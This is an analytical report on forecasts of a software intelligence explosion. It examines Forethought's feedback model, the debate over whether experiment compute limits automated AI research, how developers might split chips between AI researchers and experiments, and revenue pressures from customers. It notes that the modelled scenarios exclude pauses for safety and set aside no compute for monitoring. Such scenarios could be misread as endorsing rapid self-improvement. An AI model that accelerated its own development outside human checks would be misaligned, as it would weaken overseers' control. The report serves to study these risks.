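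The fourth row concerns the compute budget, and its cut to r looks small compared with what the paper's own equations imply. If experiment compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, then with a labour weight of 0.5 it would have produced half of the gains, and ending its growth would halve r from 4 to 2. The last two adjustments would then take r to about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start (calculated here).

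Davidson and Houlden argue in their defence that the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers can't run more such experiments than before, and the growth in compute may have helped less than it seems. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* instead gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, based on a proxy from AI labs, which cuts the returns to research about threefold and puts them below 1. No direct measurement has settled the question, and the median estimate of returns, 1.2, is close enough to 1 that a modest change in the compute adjustment reverses the direction of the forecast.

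The simulation also puts a ceiling on software progress. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and they assume that training ASARA takes 10²⁸, so software could become around 10,000 times more efficient by matching human learning. After adding a guess at how far algorithms could surpass human learning, they put the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, and call it a massive remaining uncertainty. As software approaches this ceiling, r falls steadily to zero.

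### What the simulation predicts

Davidson and Houlden run the model many times, drawing the speed-up, r, the distance to the ceiling and the penalty for parallel work at random from their ranges. In about 60% of runs, software improvements alone produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and in about 20% they produce more than ten. A year of AI progress here means overall progress at recent rates, from better software and more compute together, so three years of it requires six years of software progress. In around 40% of runs, the three years of progress happen within four months.

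GPT-2 came out three years before the first ChatGPT, which came out three years before o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. Six years of progress is about a million-fold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the paper suggests that this might turn 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million far more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed, all running on the original chips.

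In a single run calculated here with every median value, the model produces about 26 software doublings in a year, equivalent to a little over three years of overall progress. Software has recently doubled about every three months, by the paper's estimate, so the eightfold speed-up shortens the doubling time to 11 days. The doubling time falls to just under ten days over about three months, then lengthens as software approaches the ceiling, reaching 34 days by the end of the year. A constant eightfold speed-up would have produced 32 doublings.

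In the median case, the feedback loop adds little to the first year's progress. Most of that progress comes from the initial speed-up, which depends on how well suddenly abundant AI labour can use a fixed pool of experiment compute. The loop matters more in the runs with a high r and a distant ceiling, which are the ones that reach ten years of progress.

Davidson and Houlden compare these results with the median forecast in AI 2027, which they interpret as about ten years of progress in 13 months. They estimate, very roughly, a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than that. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

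### The split that the weights imply

The paper comes closest to a compute budget in a footnote on whether a company could run AI researchers equivalent to 900 times its human workforce. It assumes the company uses as much compute to run ASARA as it used to train it, about 10²¹ FLOP a second, and that each AI researcher needs as much compute as a human brain, about 10¹⁵. The company could then run a million human-equivalents, enough to give 1,000 employees about 900 each.

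Equal compute for training and running differs sharply from AI 2027, where research automation gets 6% of the chips in late 2027 and training runs get 20%. Research automation needs less compute in AI 2027 because the scenario assumes far more thinking per chip. In early 2027, Dean's 300,000 copies on 400,000 H100e do the thinking of about 17 people per H100e, compared with at most one in Forethought's footnote (calculated here). However, Dean counts words written, and a word from an AI may do less for research than a word of human thought. Eth and Davidson warn that the first ASARA might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million AI systems would do the work of a few thousand people.

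The equations can say more about the split than this footnote does. The derivation that follows is this report's own. Suppose that a developer has a fixed number of chips for its automated research and can move them freely between running AI researchers and running experiments. Call the share for researchers x, which leaves 1 − x for experiments. Labour is then proportional to x and experiment compute to 1 − x, so the research input is proportional to

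x^α × (1 − x)^(1−α).

This is largest when x equals α, so with a labour weight of 0.5, the developer should give half of these chips to running researchers. The parallel-work exponent doesn't change the answer, because in the main equations it applies to the whole research input.

In the version that gives the 15-fold speed-up, the exponent applies only to the number of researchers. If extra chips buy more copies rather than faster ones, the pace of progress is proportional to

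x^(αλ) × (1 − x)^(1−α),

which is largest when x = αλ ÷ (αλ + 1 − α). With the median values, that is 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%.

In late 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute for research automation and 35% for experiments, so researchers get about 15% of the chips used for the two combined. The table applies each split to the 6.15 million H100e that OpenBrain devotes to both.

| Basis for the split | Running researchers | Experiments | Chips running researchers (H100e) |
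|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, fourth quarter of 2027 | 15% | 85% | 0.9 million |
| Forethought's main equations | 50% | 50% | 3.1 million |
| Diminishing returns only to parallel labour | 37.5% | 62.5% | 2.3 million |
| Same, with a labour weight of one-third | 23% | 77% | 1.4 million |

The last row uses the compute weight of two-thirds from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which brings the best split much closer to AI 2027's. AI 2027's split would be the best one only if the labour weight were about 0.15 in the main equations or 0.22 in the other version.

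These equations also give a different trend from AI 2027. In Dean's table, researchers' share of the two lines falls from 30% in the first quarter of 2027 to 15% in the last. Under Forethought's assumptions, the best split stays the same throughout. Better software multiplies the thinking each chip produces whatever the split, so the developer has no reason to move chips. For the same reason, whether an H100e can do the thinking of one person or 17 affects the speed of research but not the best split. A share that falls as AI researchers become more productive makes sense only if labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other than Forethought assumes.

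The 50% figure is also no more reliable than Davidson and Houlden's assumption that labour accounts for half of software progress. The derivation ignores practical limits too, such as chips that suit one job better than the other.

### Training the next model

An automated workforce improves only when the company trains a better model or enhances the current one, and training uses chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months and treats this as the main delay in the software loop. Post-training takes much less time.

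After the median speed-up, software doubles every 11 days, so by the time a three-month run finished, the methods it started with would be eight doublings out of date (calculated here). Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training time. They deal with the later acceleration in a separate version of the model that retrains AI systems from scratch.

In this version, training runs must halve in length each time the pace of progress doubles, so the company uses some of its software gains to shorten them. If software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace doubled, it now has to double six times, with the extra doubling used to shorten the runs. The results hardly change, with the chance of three years' progress in one year at 57% in one version and 56% in the other.

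The paper gives a rough median of five doublings, but its median values imply 20 (calculated here), in which case one extra doubling matters even less. Retraining therefore has a small effect partly because progress accelerates so little in the typical run. It would have a larger effect in the most explosive cases, where the pace doubles several times.

The company offsets the demands of retraining entirely through software improvements, so the variant doesn't specify how many chips the training runs use. Eth and Davidson similarly argue that algorithmic improvements have reduced the compute needed for training and experiments in the past and might continue to do so. But shortening a run on the same chips also reduces its compute, and some improvements may only work in large runs.

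Forethought returned to this problem in a later essay on data bottlenecks, which cites figures from mid-2026. The essay argues that companies will probably have to reduce training compute for an explosion to become very fast. It also suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve r and could "very plausibly" prevent the explosion. The 2025 paper already cuts r by nearly half, from 3 to 1.7, because hardware stops growing, so the essay may be repeating that discount. The expected reduction in training compute matches the falling training share in AI 2027.

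### Customers, safety and more chips

Davidson and Houlden assume that the compute for AI research stays constant after ASARA arrives. Their model leaves out customers, so it doesn't include the speedup in research if a company could take chips from them, or the slowdown if it had to give them more.

The model also sets aside no compute for monitoring, safety research or AI that helps people reason, the last of which Forethought recommends elsewhere. Each of these uses would shrink the pool that the equations divide between labour and experiments. The scenario explicitly excludes any pause for people to understand what the AI systems are doing, make sure that development is safe or assess legal risk.

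Leaving out compute growth has the opposite effect, and the paper calls this assumption conservative. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's experiment compute grows more than fivefold between the first and last quarters of 2027. Under Forethought's main equations, that growth alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, by this report's calculation. The two forecasts therefore differ partly because only AI 2027 includes a growing supply of chips.

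*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* does allow the supply of chips to grow. Davidson and colleagues describe an explosion driven by software alone, a second in which AI also designs better chips, and a third in which AI and robots build the chip factories too. They treat extra compute for running AI systems as extra researchers, since it lets more copies of the same software run at once. They don't divide the new chips between copies and experiments. They put the chance that progress accelerates at about 50% for software alone, 75% with better chip designs and 90% with automated factories, before counting human obstacles such as regulation.

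Only a footnote in the paper mentions changing how a developer divides its compute. Chips of a new design would normally take about a year to match the existing stock of AI chips, because sales have recently doubled about once a year. A developer could have enough of the new chips for a leading training run sooner if it gave training a larger share of its chips.

Forethought's later essay on data again gives labour a weight of about half in software progress, so ten times the labour makes progress about three times as fast. But it also adds a new use of compute. Forethought argues that once AI is better than human experts, developers can no longer pay people to provide better training data. AI systems would have to think at length to produce it, using "scarce compute". This would count as synthetic data generation, which takes 22% of OpenBrain's chips at the end of 2027 and is not included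 in Forethought's equations. Forethought expects such problems to slow the explosion by less than a factor of two.

In November 2026 James Tillman argued in Forethought's *ForeWord* for using more compute to run models. Some recent models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they did in training. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained a model on maths problems, allowing up to about 24,000 tokens of thinking per problem, and periodically deleted all but the latest part of its reasoning. Its scores were still rising at 128,000 tokens, whereas a model trained in the standard way stopped improving at about the length it had trained on.

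Tillman expects the race for compute spending to shift from training models towards running them, especially in AI research, where a company might pay millions of dollars to make a discovery first. If longer thinking keeps improving results, extra chips would do more than add parallel copies, and the best share of compute for researchers might be nearer 50% than 37.5%. The public evidence comes mostly from maths and coding. He thinks the effect is strongest where partial progress is easy to recognise, and says it may take longer to reach other kinds of work.

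## The view that experiment compute will limit the acceleration

Critics of Forethought's model expect that once AI systems do the research, a developer will have enough chips to test only a fraction of their ideas, so running more AI researchers will achieve very little.

### Why each idea needs chips

AI research is largely trial and error. Researchers can rarely predict whether a new training method will work in a large model, so they train a model with it and measure the result. A company with a fixed number of chips can therefore test only a limited number of ideas each month. An automated workforce would at first get much more out of those chips by writing better code, designing better tests and stopping failed runs early. Once those gains ran out, each improvement would need more experiments than the last because good ideas get harder to find, so progress on the same chips would slow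 down.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works out the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating if thinking alone drove it, but Epoch adds that experiments probably play a big role.

The argument is strongest if experiments have to be large. If tests at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicted full-scale results, a company could run a thousand times as many. In a guest article for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab reports that his team reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran some small tests. The team found that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm the largest advances, and couldn't simply scale them up from small versions. However, this evidence comes from a period when researchers got more chips almost every year and had little reason to learn to work with fewer.

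### The formula and its ceiling

Economists express this idea with a formula in which two inputs can replace each other only up to a point. Using the same symbols as for Forethought's model, it is

R = [α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the pace of software progress, L is the thinking that goes into research and C is the compute for experiments. Each is measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight α measures how much thinking matters today compared with experiments. The new parameter, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Forethought's equation is the special case in which ρ is 0 and σ is 1.

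If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and the pace has a ceiling. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace approaches (1 − α)^(1/ρ), or 2^(1/|ρ|) with equal weights. In the equal-weight case, ρ = −1 describes a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. Infinitely fast thinking would remove only the first half, so the project could finish at most twice as fast.

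The table shows how fast progress would be with equal weights and today's experiment compute. The 900-fold row uses the increase in thinking that defines ASARA. The ceilings come from Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, and the other rows are this report's calculations.

| Thinking, compared with today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
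| 10 times | 3.2 times as fast | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 900 times | 30 | 10 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | about 6 | 2 |

These figures do not account for researchers duplicating each other's work in parallel. If the exponent of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use for this duplication also applied here, the three ceilings would fall to 8, 2.8 and 1.5, by this report's calculation.

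In AI 2027, progress by September 2027 is about 50 times as fast as it would be on the same chips without AI. With equal weights, that speedup is possible only if ρ is above about −0.18 (calculated here).

### Manufacturing data and Davidson's replies

Researchers at Epoch AI quantified this concern. They knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they looked at other industries. In 2014, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch concluded that with an elasticity this low, an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

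Davidson isn't sure how Epoch reached that figure, but he reconstructs an argument based on a ceiling on the speed of software progress. At ρ = −0.4, software progress could never exceed about six times today's pace, which is less than the eightfold jump that Davidson and Houlden later used as their median estimate for the day ASARA arrives. As progress neared the ceiling, diminishing returns would slow it down again. Davidson had been told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

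Davidson's reply is partly to question the data. The factories in such studies typically differ by a factor of about two in labour per unit of capital, and he calls it "heroic" to extrapolate from there to a workforce that has grown by several factors of ten. Studies that cover longer periods also find values closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms gradually invent production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. A factory might need decades for this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they don't establish the right value.

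He also argues that the factory data cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed. He cites a survey in which Lifland and Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was six times. That would already reach the ceiling for ρ = −0.4, even though the survey question involved no extra people, no faster thinking and nobody better than the best human. Either the eight researchers were too optimistic or ρ is closer to 0 than in manufacturing.

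Davidson's most important reply is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The obvious objection is that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are useful, and software can't increase the number of those because companies use the same efficiency gains to train more capable models. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of these large experiments that the world can run has fallen considerably over the past ten years. If they were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. However, the number of AI researchers also rose steeply during those years, which may have hidden part of a slowdown.

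Finally, he thinks ceilings as low as those from manufacturing are implausible in themselves. A ceiling below 10 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make progress ten times as fast, even though they could optimise every part of the software, run smaller experiments and invent much better methods. He also finds a ceiling below 30 somewhat implausible. There may be several routes to better AI, and limited compute would have to block all of them to stop the acceleration.

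He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the exact value within that range makes little difference until AI has increased the amount of thinking about 100,000-fold, so compute bottlenecks probably wouldn't block the early stages of an explosion. The table above only partly supports this, because at ASARA's 900-fold increase, progress is already three times faster if ρ is 0 than if it is −0.2.

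The feedback loop weakens even more. At ρ = −0.2 and with 900 times as much thinking, another 1% of thinking raises the pace of progress by only 0.2%, compared with 0.5% at ρ = 0. If Forethought's other median values stay the same, r, its measure of the loop's strength, falls from 1.2 to about 0.5. Progress then starts at a much faster pace when ASARA arrives, but slows from that moment. With those values, r stays above 1 only if ρ is above about −0.05. These figures are all calculated here.

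Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. He calls his estimate very tentative and isn't sure that he and Epoch disagree.

### Whether today's mix is balanced

Ryan Greenblatt objected to the formula's equal weights, which imply that 1% more thinking and 1% more compute would speed up progress equally today. He pointed out that nobody has shown this, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence, because compute has grown so much faster than the number of researchers.

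He imagined a company with the same chips as a real one but only one employee, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of the speed of a normal researcher. The same formula with the same weights, applied to this company, would imply that even billions of superintelligent researchers would progress only a few times as fast as Bob. But real companies with ordinary human staff already progress far faster than Bob would. The ceiling depends on where the calculation starts, and the formula gives no way to tell whether today is the right starting point.

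Historical trends are a further problem for this view. Greenblatt estimates that compute for AI experiments grew by a factor of around 100 million over 13 years, while human research labour grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the two were strong complements, the scarcer input would have become a hard limit long ago, and companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper. Instead, their spending on chips has grown.

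Davidson replied that researchers' very high salaries and constant requests for more chips show that researchers and chips are both scarce now, so equal weights are roughly right. He accepted that the history is evidence for a ρ closer to 0 if the formula counts raw compute, but it is weaker evidence against a version that counts only experiments near the size of the largest models. The number of those experiments has changed little in a decade, and a company has to keep buying more chips to hold that number steady.

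The ceiling depends heavily on the weights. For ρ = −0.2, it drops from 32 to under 8 if compute has two-thirds of the weight, as in one estimate based on a proxy from AI labs, and rises to 243 if compute has one-third. A forecaster who knew that ρ was −0.2 could therefore still be wrong about the ceiling by a factor of 30. At ρ = −0.4, lowering compute's weight from two-thirds to one-third raises the ceiling from 2.8 to 16 (calculated here).

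### What four AI companies did

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' choices. They gathered data on headcount, wages, chip rental prices and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers during that time. The more easily chips can replace people, the more a company should have increased its chips per employee in response.

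Counting raw compute gave an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that each time the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies used about six times as much research compute per employee. This would make compute and thinking easy substitutes, so limited compute would put no ceiling on the gains from more thinking.

They then measured compute by the number of full-size experiments it could run, dividing research compute by the compute of the largest training runs. Full-size experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, because training runs have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity has no meaning in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If the elasticity were 0, extra thinking without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

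The two results lead to opposite forecasts. If the elasticity is above 1, Forethought's median values easily meet Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion, which is only that the exponent for parallel work (0.6) is larger than the rate at which improvements become harder to find (0.25). If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed team of humans would speed up even without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

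Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimates would be wrong if the true fraction changed over the decade, though not if it was constant at some other value. The assumption weakens the estimate for full-size experiments most, because it implies that a company could always run the same number of them. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Their headcounts also include sales and operations staff.

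The estimate for raw compute is also sensitive to how compute is priced. Better algorithms let each chip do more research, so the effective price of compute is lower than its rental price. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for this, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, in the middle of Davidson's range, and a ceiling of roughly 300 (calculated here). The adjusted elasticity may be the most useful number in the paper, but it still counts raw compute, so it doesn't show whether the experiments must be large.

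### Limits that more chips would not lift

Research may also slow for reasons other than a shortage of chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts making goods with making discoveries. A company that doubles everything in a factory can make at least twice as many of the same goods. But a second team of researchers that repeats the first team's work adds nothing, because a second copy of the same discovery is no use. Extra researchers help only if they can divide a problem, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results.

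Forethought's model allows for some waste from parallel work, but every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell thinks this can't be right. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try a change, see what happens and then try the next one.

Trammell sees the same limits in AI research. Some calculations in each training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run's sequence of steps. A million AI researchers also need a way to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. He calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". Whether an explosion happens then depends on progress in this technology, as well as on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much extra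 research helps.

If it improves at least as fast as the automated workforce grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI itself, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support steady growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't cause continued acceleration.

AI researchers could be much easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and records instantly. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. After that, there might still be a ceiling beyond which adding more agents doesn't help. There is very little evidence on how high it is. Trammell suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently.

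The limits Trammell describes imply a different use of chips than a shortage of experiment compute would. If researchers can't coordinate, extra chips help more by making each copy think faster than by running more copies, so a developer should choose a point nearer the fast end of the range Dean calculates for OpenBrain. If experiments must run one after another and take too long, more copies or more experiment compute wouldn't help much, and the developer might as well use the chips for something else.

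### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much each step of the feedback loop responds to the one before. Better algorithms lead to more capable AI, which leads to more research effort, which leads to better algorithms. If the product of these responses is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating on a fixed supply of inputs. A shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or human researchers would weaken a response somewhere in the loop, so the method doesn't require choosing a formula for combining thinking and experiments.

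They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate from Epoch's data that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold each year, so they take the return to research to be 1. Research effort then has to double for every 4.5 points for progress to continue at the same pace, or grow by about 15% for each point.

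Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model the company released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a productivity gain of 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress doesn't yet speed up further progress enough to keep accelerating, but that the gain per point is growing and could pass the threshold in the near future.

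The calculation depends on how a company divides its research budget. If it does so sensibly, each input's share of spending equals its weight in producing research. The extra research effort from a one-point gain is then the share spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how far a better model can replace additional copies. Older estimates put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3. For the extra effort to reach 15%, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, and at the low end of the estimates even the whole budget would fall slightly short (calculated here). The factor comes from a 2023 study and may be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share spent on running AI researchers.

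They also describe a problem that more experiments might not solve. They cite estimates that algorithms for pre-training improve by 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones. Some advances may therefore help only in larger training runs. In an extreme version they work through, capability stops improving once algorithms are good enough for the largest run the chips allow, however much research the company does.

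One proposal for testing whether thinking can replace experiments is to ask managers at AI companies how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Another is to run experiments that give teams random amounts of each. The survey is cheap but might not settle the question, because a doubling is too small to show much difference. With equal weights on researchers and compute, twice the researchers would speed up progress by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 38% if it is −0.4. With a hundred times the researchers, progress would be 10 times as fast in the first case and 3.9 times as fast in the second (calculated here), but managers would find that question much harder to answer.

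Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped write the paper, gave their own view in a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed. Their co-authors include Davidson, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The group accepts that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this much better.

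### How a developer should divide its chips

None of these papers works out how a company should divide its chips between AI researchers and experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper on when AI can replace human thinking in research, leaves the allocation of compute among all its uses to future work. The derivation in this report extends the one for Forethought's equations.

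Suppose again that x is the share of these chips that runs AI researchers, 1 − x is the share for experiments and the weights are equal. Let P be the amount of thinking each chip produces, which is 1 at a starting point where an equal split would be best. The formula becomes

R = [½ × (P × x)^ρ + ½ × (1 − x)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is largest when one more chip would add as much to research as it would to experiments, which happens when

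x ÷ (1 − x) = P^(ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)), or equivalently P^(σ − 1).

When ρ is 0, the exponent is zero, so the best split of compute never changes, as in Forethought's model. When ρ is negative, the exponent is also negative, so the best share for researchers falls as each chip produces more thinking.

| Thinking per chip | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
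| 10 times | 50% | 41% | 34% | 24% |
| 100 times | 50% | 32% | 21% | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 24% | 12% | 3% |

A company can't do much with extra thinking unless it also runs more experiments. When its AI researchers become ten times as productive, it can do the thinking it needs on fewer chips and use the rest to test ideas. The total amount of thinking still rises, but less than tenfold.

In AI 2027's table, AI researchers' share of the combined compute for AI researchers and experiments falls from 30% to 15% during 2027. This shift toward experiments is right for a developer whose thinking and experiments are complements.

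The size of the shift is harder to justify. At ρ = −0.4, OpenBrain should cut the share from 30% to 15% only if each chip produces about 25 times as much useful thinking by the end of the year. At ρ = −0.2, each chip would have to produce about 240 times as much. Dean's figures for copies and speed imply that each chip produces only about 1.7 times as many words (all calculated here), so the rest would have to come from better thinking. At ρ = −0.4, each word would have to be about 15 times as useful, which seems possible in a year when the scenario's models go from excellent programmers to researchers better than any human. At ρ = −0.2, each word would have to be about 140 times as useful, which is much harder to believe. OpenBrain's budget therefore fits strong complements better than the mild ones that Davidson expects.

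This conflicts with how fast OpenBrain progresses. Its 50-fold speed-up requires a ρ above −0.18 if the weights are equal, but the fall in its researchers' share suggests a ρ nearer −0.4. Giving thinking more weight would raise the ceiling and reduce the conflict, but Dean doesn't say what weights he would use.

The result also assumes that better software reduces the compute needed for thinking faster than it reduces the compute needed for useful experiments. If both fall at the same rate, as Davidson's reply suggests they might, the best split doesn't change, even when thinking and experiments are complements. If useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest training runs, software may hardly reduce the compute they need, and the best split shifts toward experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's elasticity estimate of 2.58 were right, the company should instead shift chips toward thinking,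 and a tenfold gain in thinking per chip would justify giving researchers 97% of the chips (calculated here).

Even if AI labor and experiment compute are complements, the prediction that AI researchers' share of compute will fall applies to a company that has already automated its research. Before that, AI agents take over more tasks as they improve, so it makes sense for their share to rise. In AI 2027, AI researchers' share of the compute used for AI researchers and experiments grows from 20% in 2024 to 40% in 2026 before it starts to fall. OpenAI appears to be in the rising phase. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 report that the share of research compute spent on running coding models inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1%.

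## The view that paying customers will keep a large share

A developer that moves chips from customers to research still has to pay for those chips. People who expect customers to keep a large share of compute argue that customers' fees, and the investment a growing business attracts, determine how many chips the developer will have next year.

### Customers pay for the next chips

Anthropic's S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, shows how much a developer can owe for compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company has signed compute deals worth roughly $800 billion. Five of the largest would cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice what Anthropic was earning in the second quarter of 2026. It can't cancel most of them, and it owes Google and Amazon a minimum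 sum even if it leaves the chips idle. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If Anthropic cut their service and they left, it would lose their revenue and still owe the money for the compute.

Revenue also affects which company gets the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Both were adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so their share was growing, which costs money. Anthropic signed large expansion deals with Amazon and Google in April 2026, just after its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. Epoch AI thinks the two developers are the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in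 the price of renting AI chips that year. In such a market, a developer that turns customers away may help a rival outbid it for chips.

Existing customers can also come to spend much more than they do now. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of customers who spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier would now be spending about $900, even after counting those who left. A developer that rations these customers' compute gives up this growth in spending as well as current revenue.

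Investors can pay for some of the chips before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that the leading developers' plans cost far more than their current profits, but that financing is unlikely to be Anthropic's immediate obstacle. Anthropic's lenders and suppliers are presumably counting on its revenue to keep growing, and might be less generous if it stopped pursuing that growth.

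### The value of ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue more broadly in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. They think developers will earn more from automating office work than from building brilliant AI scientists.

Erdil and Barnett start with the sources of past growth. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Official statistics attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research added about as much. Research therefore explains only about a fifth of the growth, while investment in capital explains about half. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, which makes ordinary work a much bigger market for automation.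 A company also captures only part of the value of its research, because other firms benefit from its discoveries.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research before other work. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. Others require laboratory work, or managing people and long projects. An AI system that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too.

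The argument about skills is more convincing for medicine than for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. The growth figures are also a poor guide to how an AI developer will behave, because they measure what research contributes to a whole economy, and a developer's research produces the thing it sells. Anthropic uses at least two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal work, far more than the economy-wide figures would suggest.

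The prediction about where the money would come from has held up better. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use its Claude models to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Erdil now has a commercial interest in this view because he and Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the two dismissed an intelligence explosion as implausible but expected the economy to double every year or two.

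### How GATE divides compute

Epoch AI also built *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation in which a single planner divides all the compute between training and inference. The planner tries to maximize the value people get from consumption over time, with future consumption counting for less than present consumption.

Training lets AI do new kinds of tasks. Inference runs more AI systems on tasks that AI can already do, and it can help a smaller model do somewhat harder tasks by giving it more computation per task. But if a task is too complex for the model, no amount of inference is enough, and the planner has to train a larger one. Using compute for training instead of inference therefore reduces output now but lets AI do more later.

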